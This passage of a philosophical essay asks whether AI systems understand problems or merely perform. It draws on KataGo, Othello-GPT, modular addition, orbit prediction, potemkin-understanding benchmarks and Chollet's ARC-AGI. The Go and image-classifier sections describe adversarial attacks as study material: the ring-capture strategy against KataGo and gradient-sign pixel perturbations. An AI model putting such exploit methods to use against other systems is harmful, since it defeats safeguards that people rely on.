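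Block accepts that the table may be physically impossible here, but he imagines a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and the table fits inside a head. One imaginary case is enough because he wants to refute a claim about what intelligence is. According to McDermott, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot reply that Turing never offered a definition. He claimed only that a machine that does well in his test does in fact think, so a machine that can't exist is not a counterexample to his claim.

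This reply makes real performance better evidence of understanding than Block's example suggests. Suppose we think a system has a 50% chance of understanding a subject. We give it a long, unpredictable exam that 95% of systems with understanding and 5% of those without it would pass. If it passes, the probability that it understands the subject rises to 95%. Block's table doesn't change that 5%, because we will never have one to test. But if developers could train their systems on leaked questions, half of those without understanding might pass, and a pass would raise the probability to only about 66%.

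Jones's trick is also physically possible, unlike the table, because a system can do without a reply to every possible question if it has good replies to the ones people usually ask. The size argument therefore rules out pure storage only when the questions come from a range too large to store and too varied to predict. For example, there are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, allowing leading zeros, so a program that correctly adds pairs chosen at random must have some method of adding. A pocket calculator can do this too, so a general method may still not amount to understanding.

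McDermott thinks even the full table might be intelligent. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing a calculation with a list of its results. If a program could model a human mind, an automatic process could in principle turn it into a huge table that gives the same replies. He argues we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program. But this assumes that replacing a calculation with its stored results preserves understanding. It may not, since someone can memorize times tables without understanding multiplication.

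### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. This is one of the first rules beginners learn.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it uses a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves as it searches through possible continuations. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only in games against fixed versions of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It therefore learned how to beat KataGo rather than how to play Go well.

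Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that KataGo's developers had chosen. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but these wins were close to a technicality. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

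They trained a new adversary against the protected version. It used about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo, and it found a much more interesting weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a ring, and then captures the ring. Its results depended on how much KataGo searched:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
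| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the protected version and the others are for the original. This difference matters little because the adversary also beat the original 97.3% of the time at 4,096 steps. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at that setting is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million steps, KataGo takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

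KataGo beats human professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo. So even within a single game, players can't always be ranked by who beats whom, and no set of ratings could correctly predict all of these results.

People can use the strategy too. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat KataGo and four other strong programs, so the weakness isn't limited to one network.

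In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 search steps per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 steps and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that KataGo's developer added more attack positions to its training in February 2024, and that a retrained adversary using a larger, oblong ring won 56% of games at 65,536 steps.

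The repairs did make the attack harder, because the adversary needed more computing power for each improvement in its win rate. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that, with much more practice of this kind, exploiting KataGo could take too much computing power to be practical.

### Did KataGo know what a captured group is?

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. It had built the captured ring of stones itself and had treated it as safe.

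KataGo seems to lack a general concept of capture. The rule is the same for every shape, so someone who understands it can count the empty points next to a ring as they would for any other group. KataGo may instead have learned many separate estimates for familiar shapes. The repairs fit this reading, because training on some rings left it vulnerable to attacks with others.

We could also see this flaw as a blind spot. KataGo attacks and defends groups superbly in ordinary games, which would be very surprising if it had no grasp of capture. As far as Wang and colleagues know, the enthusiasts and professionals who had used the program since 2019 had never exploited the flaw. The contest was also unlike anything a human champion faces, because nobody can consult a copy of a champion's judgement before each move and play thousands of games against them while they learn nothing. If we could,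 we might find strange weaknesses in people too.

### Images that fool classifiers

Researchers had already disagreed about similar failures in programs that recognise images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues started with a picture that a classifier labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they changed it too slightly for people to notice, the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

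They worked out, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would push the classifier towards a mistake, then changed every pixel slightly in that direction. Suppose each of 10,000 pixel changes shifts the classifier's score by 0.0001. The shifts add up to 1 if they all point the same way, but typically to only about 0.01 if their directions are random, because they mostly cancel. This is why a classifier can withstand ordinary noise but fail on a carefully designed pattern that is just as faint.

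Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such classifiers worked on natural images without having learned the concepts behind the labels. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued similarly in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). One of his examples was a program that labeled a parking sign covered in stickers as a well-stocked refrigerator.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, describes an experiment that complicates this conclusion. They took photographs from ten categories, such as cats and dogs, and altered each one almost invisibly so that a classifier would put it in another, randomly chosen category. They then labelled each photograph with its new category, so a picture that anyone would call a cat might be labelled "dog". When they trained a new classifier on these pictures alone, it correctly classified about 63%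 of ordinary photographs, compared with 10% for guessing.

The new classifier could do this only if the faint patterns carried real information about the categories. Classifiers can therefore use features of the world that people don't see, and some of their strange errors come from relying on these features. But this doesn't show that they have our concept of a dog. We call something a dog because of the kind of animal it is, and a faint pattern in a photograph wouldn't change our minds. A classifier whose label changes with such a pattern may instead have learned which patterns usually go with the label.

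Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to human optical illusions. We see two equal lines as unequal if one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has inverted ones, but nobody concludes that we lack the concept of length. They point out that every intelligent system has blind spots, and argue that a surprising error on its own doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who infers too much from one failure. But people can measure the lines and accept the result, and we would doubt that someone had the concept of length if no measurement ever changed their mind.

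### Telling a blind spot from a missing concept

Since a single error fits both readings, we need to know how a system behaves around the error:

| What to check | Suggests a blind spot | Suggests a missing concept |
|---|---|---|
| Where the system fails | Only when one particular feature is present | In many unfamiliar cases that need the concept |
| Whether it can check its answer another way | It finds and corrects the error | It repeats the error or ignores the check |
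| What happens after correction | It also gets new cases of the same kind right | It gets right only cases like those it practised |

KataGo's failures depended on the presence of a ring of stones, which suggests a blind spot. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed only by the stone that completed the ring. The network's activity was similar in both positions up to its 25th layer, then differed strongly in a few places in the 26th. Training against the attack changed the activity in similar places. This could mean that one part of the network misjudges rings while the rest works well, but it doesn't show what that part calculates.

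The effect of search is harder to interpret. KataGo lost less often when it searched more, as we would expect if it could partly check its own judgement. But search isn't an independent check, because KataGo uses the same network to choose which continuations to examine and to evaluate the positions they lead to. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, the search may never look closely at the moves that capture it.

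The failed repairs are the best evidence that KataGo lacks a concept. A person who lost one large ring and saw why would probably watch for rings of other sizes too. KataGo practised against many ring attacks and still lost to a new version. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the adversary trained specifically to find what the repairs had missed. For a fairer test, researchers could let KataGo practise with small round rings and then test it on large, oblong and figure-of-eight ones that no adversary had chosen. If it judged these correctly, the first failure was probably a blind spot rather than a missing concept.

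The evidence so far suggests that KataGo's network has learned a lot about capture without learning the general rule. The surrounding software contains that rule and correctly removes groups of any shape, but only after they have been captured. A human player who is unsure about a ring of stones can apply the rule beforehand by counting the empty points next to it.

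## What understanding a problem consists in

Anyone who has learned Go can recite the rule of capture, but a player shows they understand it by using it to check a position they are unsure about. Most philosophers who write about understanding think it involves being able to use information, not just having it. They disagree about which uses matter, and their answers suggest different tests for AI systems.

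### Two students and a braking car

Leo and Mina are learning how far a car travels after the driver brakes. Their textbook gives this formula:

d = v² / (2a)

- d is the distance in metres.
- v is the speed at which braking starts, in metres per second.
- a is the speed that the brakes remove each second.

If a is 5, a car travelling at 10 metres per second stops after 100/10 = 10 metres, and one travelling at 20 stops after 400/10 = 40 metres. Both students get these answers.

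Mina also knows why doubling the speed quadruples the distance. The faster car takes 4 seconds to stop instead of 2, and its average speed while braking is 10 metres per second instead of 5, so it travels for twice as long at twice the average speed.

The philosopher Stephen Grimm thinks that when we understand something, we grasp how its parts depend on one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), he compares this grasp to a "mobile" map, on which we can change one part and see what happens to the rest. Mina's map connects the car's starting speed to its stopping time and average speed, and connects those two to the stopping distance. If the brakes are half as strong, she can tell that the car takes twice as long to stop but has the same average speed while stopping, so the distance doubles.

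Leo can get that answer by putting a smaller number into the formula, so he seems to grasp some of the dependencies too. He has difficulty when a question doesn't fit the formula. Suppose the car only slows from 20 to 10 metres per second. Mina works out that this takes 2 seconds at an average of 15 metres per second, so the car travels 30 metres. Leo might put the change in speed into the formula and answer 10 metres.

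James Woodward's 2003 account of causal explanation offers a general standard for such cases, which is that an explanation should let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Mina can say what would happen if the road were icy, and that repainting the car would change nothing. Examiners can easily apply the standard by counting how many of these questions someone gets right, but they have to vary the questions because Leo could memorise answers to the usual ones.

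Alison Hills describes understanding why something is true as a kind of control over the connection between a reason and what it explains. Someone with this control can draw new conclusions from the connection. If Mina tells Leo that the distance quadruples because the time and the average speed both double, Leo can repeat this correct explanation in an exam, but he may still answer 10 when asked about the car slowing from 20 to 10.

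Kareem Khalifa objects that understanding is just knowing a correct explanation, and that the abilities involved are nothing special. Bradford Skow replies that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid without understanding why acid has that effect. But if understanding always required a deeper explanation, nobody would understand anything. Grimm points out that we can understand why chopping onions makes our eyes water without knowing the chemistry. Mina doesn't know how brake pads slow a wheel, so an engineer understands braking better than she does, but it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't understand the formula.

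The formula is also slightly false. It assumes that the brakes remove speed at a constant rate and that the air doesn't slow the car at all. Catherine Elgin argues that such idealisations can still give us understanding, as a paint sample can show us a colour even if its shade is slightly wrong. Michael Strevens holds that a good idealisation leaves out what makes no difference to the thing we want to explain. At town speeds, the air slows a car far less than its brakes do, so ignoring it makes little difference. An AI's internal model may likewise be inaccurate but good enough for understanding, provided that it leaves out the right things.

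### Which accounts allow degrees or require consciousness

All four accounts fit the idea that understanding comes in degrees, since a person may be able to anticipate more or fewer changes. *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019) explicitly treats understanding as a matter of degree. On its account, someone must be sufficiently committed to a theory to understand a subject through it. How well they understand the subject then depends on how well they can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how justified their commitment is. How much is enough for us to say outright that someone understands depends on the context. A driving instructor might say that Leo understands stopping distances, while a physics teacher would not.

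Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, also treats grasp as a matter of degree. He thinks we grasp a property to the extent that we can recognise instances of it. If Mina notices that a ball rolling up a steady slope slows down in the same way as the car, she has a better grasp of steady braking than someone who recognises it only in cars.

None of these accounts mentions consciousness as a requirement. Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often wrongly think they understand how a helicopter gets off the ground or how pedals drive a bicycle. Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that we can't always tell whether we understand something.

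One kind of understanding does seem to require experience. In *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, McSweeney calls it "phenomenal understanding". Her example is Mary, who has lived in a black-and-white laboratory and then sees a red rose for the first time. Mary gains a grasp of redness, although she may not learn any new facts. An AI system without experiences could not understand redness in this sense, however well it answered questions about it. But it isn't clear that Mina needs anything similar to understand braking distances, so consciousness may matter for only some problems.

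### From accounts to tests

These accounts suggest at least three tests that don't depend on consciousness. We can change the problem, as we did when we let the car slow down without stopping, and see whether the system adapts. We can ask the system to explain an idea and then apply it, since Leo could pass either part alone. And we can look inside the system for something like Mina's map.

The philosopher John Greco distinguishes what we understand from the representation through which we understand it. A map of Manhattan can help us understand the layout of the streets, but only if we use it. Researchers who find a map inside a system therefore still have to show that the system uses it. They can do this by altering the map and checking whether the system's answers change to match.

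### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so it takes some work to tell from a list of moves who holds which square.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They held back every game with a particular opening, about a quarter of the possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in those games. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that memorization therefore can't account for the model's success.

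Li and colleagues then trained *probes*, small programs that read a fact from a network's internal activity, to classify each square as black, white or empty. Simple probes often failed, but more flexible ones were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. This didn't settle whether the network itself represented the board, because a flexible probe might compute the board from information that the network stores but never puts together. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes were almost perfect if they classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, because Othello-GPT recorded the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

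The best evidence came from changing this record. When Li and colleagues switched a disc in it from black to white, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Li compares the network to a crow that listens to Othello players through a window and begins to call out legal moves. Seeds on its perch form a pattern that matches the board. If we rearrange the seeds and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it must be using the seeds to choose its moves.

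However, Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT relies on its board less towards the end of a game, perhaps because simple shortcuts work well when few squares are left. Another team found many narrow rules inside the network, including some that track how late it is in the game and favour squares at the edge.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on such sums with a cycle of 113 numbers, so that 55 + 71 is 13 instead of 126. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on new sums, which suggests it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. This happened only when training penalised large internal weights, which favours simpler solutions.

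Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. We can follow the method with 9 + 5 on a clock:

1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes an angle of 270° and 5 becomes 150°.
2. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on a circle. For 270° these are 0 and −1, and for 150° they are about −0.87 and 0.5.
3. It combines them using two standard identities:
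   - cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
   - sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87
4. The point with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is at 60°, which is 2 on the clock.

The network never has to subtract 12, because going past the top of the circle has the same effect.

With 113 numbers on a circle, neighbouring answers are only about 3 degrees apart. The network scores each possible answer by a cosine that is 1 for the right answer and about 0.998 for its neighbours, so it could easily confuse them. It avoids this by doing the same calculation on five circles at once, each of which spaces the numbers differently, so that only the right answer scores highly on all five.

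Beckmann and Queloz regard this as a clear case of grasping a principle, since one short method replaces thousands of memorised sums and also works for new ones. The network has indeed gone beyond memory, but so has Leo, whose short method works for speeds he has never seen. The network uses the identities in step 3 as Leo uses his formula, and nothing in the experiment shows that it grasps why they hold. The experiment also didn't test the network on a problem that its method doesn't fit, such as a sum on a cycle of 100 numbers. It therefore shows that a network can discover a general rule by itself, which Leo didn't do, but not that the network has the kind of understanding Mina has.

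### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of planets as ellipses, which allowed very good predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to problems the ellipses could not help with. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the law that explains them.

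They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. The 109-million-parameter model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems outside its training data.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further, this time to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none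 was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is a mass, so the force didn't depend on distance. When they repeated the procedure with a model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the program found Newton's law.

The test may be a little harsh. The force on a planet depends directly on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could predict orbits very well without learning anything about it. This can't explain the formulas that ignore distance, though, since distance can be calculated from the positions. The network predicts the planet's motion accurately but hasn't learned the force acting on it.

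Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. Nothing in this encoding indicated that neighbouring intervals were close together, and the network learned this only roughly during training. Liu and colleagues found that it represented the points of a circular orbit as a fuzzy cloud. Because it couldn't represent distances accurately, it couldn't calculate a force that depends on them.

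They gave the network ordinary continuous coordinates, added noise to its training data to keep small errors from building up, and limited how many past positions it could use. With a long history of positions, the improved network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force. This makes sense because, over short steps, Newton's laws determine the next position from the last two, while fitting an ellipse takes more points.

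So a transformer can come to represent forces, and whether it does depends on choices that may not show up in its prediction score. But people who already knew Newton's laws chose the short history. Finding forces inside the network also doesn't show that it can use them in a new task, which the earlier network failed to do.

### A map for one purpose only

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello, with results that seem to conflict with those for Othello-GPT. They created small tasks by randomly assigning each board a 0 or a 1, so that the right answer depended only on the board. After a little training on such a task, a network that represents boards should give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. The trained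 one scored only 0.62 at giving different answers for different boards, while the untrained one scored 0.84. Yet the trained network's top-ranked moves were legal about 90% of the time.

The networks tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

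These were different networks from Othello-GPT, so the two results may not describe the same system, but they are compatible even if they do. A network can keep a record of the board and use it only to choose legal moves. By Elgin's standard, it may have a good idealisation for finding legal moves, because the discs it gets wrong don't affect which moves are legal. But someone who understands Othello can also use the position to say who has more discs. Vafa and colleagues tested networks on questions like this one, and those that relied more on the board when learning the invented tasks also learned to answer these questions better.

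### Explaining an idea and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) compared how well language models define ideas with how well they apply them. The researchers argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand ideas in a few regular ways, so a handful of questions can usually reveal whether someone has understood. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define it and write it incorrectly. If a language model can misunderstand in ways that people never do, it may pass the same exam without understanding. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly consisted only of painted fronts.

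In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't.

They tested seven models on 32 ideas from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the ideas correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to judge whether something was an example of the idea, produce an example, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. In a separate test, each model produced an example or a non-example and later had to say which it was. The table gives the share of wrong answers on the first three tasks when the model had defined the idea correctly, and the share of disagreements on the last:

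| Model | Judging examples | Producing examples | Editing examples | Disagreeing with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |
| All models tested | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

Mancoridis and colleagues double the raw rates of error in judging examples and of self-disagreement, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time. Their reported rate of 0.55 for judging examples therefore means that models were wrong about 27.5% of the time.

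The last column shows that models fail in different ways. DeepSeek-R1's answers were almost always consistent with each other, but it got half of the edits wrong, as we would expect from someone with a stable misconception. Claude 3.5 made fewer editing mistakes but often contradicted itself. It is hard to say that a model holds any one view of an idea if its answers to two questions about it conflict.

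One weakness of the study is that it assumes people don't fail in these ways but doesn't include scores from people to show it. Mancoridis and colleagues instead give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the idea would not make. Plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy (continuing something because of what one has already spent on it) and still misjudge whether a stranger's story is a case of it, though failing to rhyme is more surprising. The study also used models from 2024 and early 2025, so its error rates don't show how often current models fail.

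Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a different mismatch in 2025 by tracing how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. The model runs several processes in parallel, which together give 95. One estimates that the sum is around 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and a third works out that its last two digits are 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

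This is good evidence that we can't use a model's explanation to find out how it reached an answer. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't understand addition, because the school method is a correct explanation of why the answer is 95. People can also understand a sum without knowing how their brains produced the answer. Mina might recall the answer 40 from last week's homework and then explain it by stopping times and average speeds. Her explanation would be wrong about how she got the answer, but it would still show that she understands braking. To find out whether the model can do more than repeat the school method, we would have to ask it to adapt the method, for example to a number system that carries at 8 instead of 10.

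### Three levels and a mixture

Beckmann and Queloz use results like these to argue that language models can understand in some ways. They distinguish three levels of understanding, all of which involve seeing connections.

At the level of *conceptual understanding*, a model connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appears when the model receives the Golden Gate Bridge's name, a description of it in another language or a photograph of it. When they fixed this pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore influences the model's output and doesn't just accompany mentions of the bridge.

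*State-of-the-world understanding* connects such concepts into facts, for example that the bridge is in San Francisco. It also includes tracking facts that change, as Othello-GPT does with its board. The highest level, *principled understanding*, connects many facts through one rule. The main example is modular addition.

Even if we accept all three levels, a good answer doesn't show that a model is using the highest one. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work at the same time, from memorised text to general rules, with little central control. Researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of simple arguments, but the model's other associations can outweigh it. The model is less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an argument about apples and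 fruit, although Beckmann and Queloz count both as valid.

Another experiment suggests that we can partly separate these mechanisms. Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but mostly kept its ability to reason logically.

People also rely on shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from language models in that they can notice and override their shortcuts, and try to explain as much as possible with a few principles. Keil's work on bicycles and helicopters suggests that this may overestimate people. Beckmann and Queloz also wrote that language models are usually bad at discovering a new rule while solving a problem, but this has been less true since Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

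### Words without the world

The best-known argument against all this is in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages. It cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing. But when the other person writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

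Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language that a speaker wants to convey. A system that learns only from words is given one side of this relation, so in their view it cannot learn the other.

The octopus story now looks wrong as a prediction about performance, since a language model that can answer PhD-level science questions can also suggest what to do about a bear. Bender and Koller could answer that the model was trained on advice from people who knew what bears are, while the octopus had seen only small talk. Their claim about meaning doesn't depend on how useful the answers are.

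Othello-GPT is a more direct challenge, because it learned only from the names of moves and still built a record of the board, which it had never seen. This shows that words alone can reveal a lot about the structure of what they describe. But the moves in a game of Othello completely determine the board, whereas no collection of texts determines the state of the world. Othello-GPT also has no connection to any actual discs. That connection isn't needed for understanding under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls explanatory internalism, the view that understanding means grasping how pieces of information support one another. Externalists think understanding requires a grasp of real relations in the world, and if they are right, the missing connection matters much more.

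Some later replies try to supply that connection. Many models now learn from images as well as text, and the Golden Gate Bridge pattern responds to both. Bender and Koller can accept this, because their argument was about systems that learn from words alone. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2025) argue that training itself gives a model's internal states the function of representing things. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive. Similarly, training keeps the states that help a model predict correctly. This explains how a model could misrepresent something, since a state whose function is to represent the bridge is in error when it is active for something else. But one could still object that text-only training selects states for predicting words about bridges, not for tracking bridges.

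In a 2022 survey of 480 people who work on language processing, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cite the survey in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023). They suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems, and that human understanding is only one of them.

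### Yes or no, or more or less

The experiments fit this suggestion better than the idea that understanding is a single yes-or-no property. Othello-GPT passes the test of using an internal model, but similar networks fail to use the same information when it would help with a new task. DeepSeek-R1 could define an idea, but it judged examples correctly about three quarters of the time and edited them correctly only half of the time. If understanding were all or nothing, we would have to decide which of these results counts, and the philosophical accounts differ on that.

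Mancoridis and colleagues define understanding as all or nothing, so a system understands an idea only if it gets every relevant case right. This definition is useful for testing whether an exam is valid, because a single unexpected failure shows that passing the exam doesn't guarantee understanding. But it is far too strict as an account of understanding, since it implies that a poet who misjudges one unusual sonnet doesn't understand sonnets.

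Even if the scores vary by degree, whether a system understands at all could still be a yes-or-no question. If understanding requires consciousness, or a connection to the world that language models lack, the models may understand nothing, however well they score. These experiments cannot rule this out, because they do not test for experience or settle what words refer to. But by this standard, the network that memorised its sums is no different from the same network after it had learned to add on a circle. That difference is real, and we need differences of this kind to say whether a system grasps a particular problem.

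Understanding can come in degrees without all systems falling on one scale. A system can adapt, explain or use an internal model without doing the other two, so combining these into one score would require weights, as it does for performance. We learn more from knowing which problem a system can handle and how far we can change that problem before the system fails. For example, we can say that Mina understands how a car stops when its brakes work steadily, but we would have to ask her whether she also understands what happens when they overheat on a long descent.

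## Whether understanding can be separated from performance

If Mina does understand what happens when brakes overheat, she will probably get new questions about it right, and a longer exam would show this. If her understanding could never affect any of her answers, it would be no help in predicting them. This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to classify AI systems by understanding instead of performance:

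1. Understanding a problem either changes what a system can do in unfamiliar cases or it doesn't.
2. If it does, a broad enough performance test will detect it, so we don't need a separate criterion.
3. If it doesn't, it can't help us predict what the system will do.
4. Therefore the understanding criterion is either unnecessary or useless for prediction.

### If understanding makes a difference

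Every real test is finite, so it may not be broad enough. Suppose a system answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake. A system that gets 1% of such questions wrong would do this only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so we can be fairly confident that the tested system's error rate is below 1%. But this applies only to questions of the same kind. If all 300 were about cold brakes, we would still know little about how well the system answers questions about hot brakes.

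Knowing how a system works can justify predictions that its past scores can't. Checking a calculator on all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers would take over 3,000 years at a billion pairs per second. But an engineer who has studied the circuit can trust it after a few checks, because the circuit handles every digit by the same rule. Inspection can also reveal problems that tests miss. If a program is written to work perfectly until 2030 and then delete its user's files, reading the code will reveal this even though the program passes ordinary tests in 2026.

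This is a good reply to anyone who thinks past scores are all the evidence we need. But the engineer is still predicting performance, and she needn't believe that the calculator understands addition. A defender of the performance criterion can say that "performance" always meant what a system would do in every case, tested or not, and that inner workings are one source of evidence about it. The two sides then disagree much less. Researchers can trace how small networks work but only parts of how large language models do, so tests still provide most of the evidence about current systems.

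### If it makes none

If two systems would give the same answers to every possible question, but only one understands the questions, knowing which one understands can't help us predict their answers. We will rarely meet such a pair, however, because systems that work differently nearly always behave differently in some situation. For example, Block's table of stored conversations matches a sensible person for an hour, but it contains no replies beyond that point.

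People also care about understanding for reasons other than prediction. Someone who receives a kind letter after a funeral may care whether the sender meant it, even if a program would have produced the same words. Understanding that has no effects could therefore still matter, even though the dilemma shows that it is useless for prediction.

### Chollet's middle position

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, offers a position between the two criteria. Chollet treats skill as only the output of intelligence. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the "generalization difficulty" of the tasks. Priors are what the system has before learning, such as rules its programmers built in. Generalization difficulty is roughly how far the tasks differ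 from what the system has practised.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the definition as the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed. Suppose two programs reach the same level at a card game, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first learned a thousand times more efficiently. If programmers had given the first program a list of winning strategies, its quick progress would count for much less.

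The definition explains what is wrong with Block's table without mentioning consciousness. The programmers supplied every reply in advance, so the table has enormous priors and acquires no skill. Like the performance criterion, the definition relies on what a system does, but it also requires us to know the system's history, since the same score can reflect fast learning or extensive preparation.

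It matches one common use of the word "intelligent". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that people more often call children gifted if they learn fast than if they are "walking encyclopedias". But *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. A doctor who could no longer form new memories might still diagnose patients brilliantly. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) deals with such cases by separating the useful structure a system already has from how much it gains per unit of energy used in learning. A system that has stopped learning scores zero on the second measure but not on the first.

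Chollet also accepts that intelligence is always relative to a scope of tasks. Someone has to choose that scope, so his definition doesn't avoid the problem of weights.

### The ARC-AGI record

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to put this idea into practice. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the second grid in each pair follows from the first by a hidden rule, such as "move the shape until it touches the dot". The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks rely only on basic ideas, such as objects and counting, so that knowing many facts gives little advantage.

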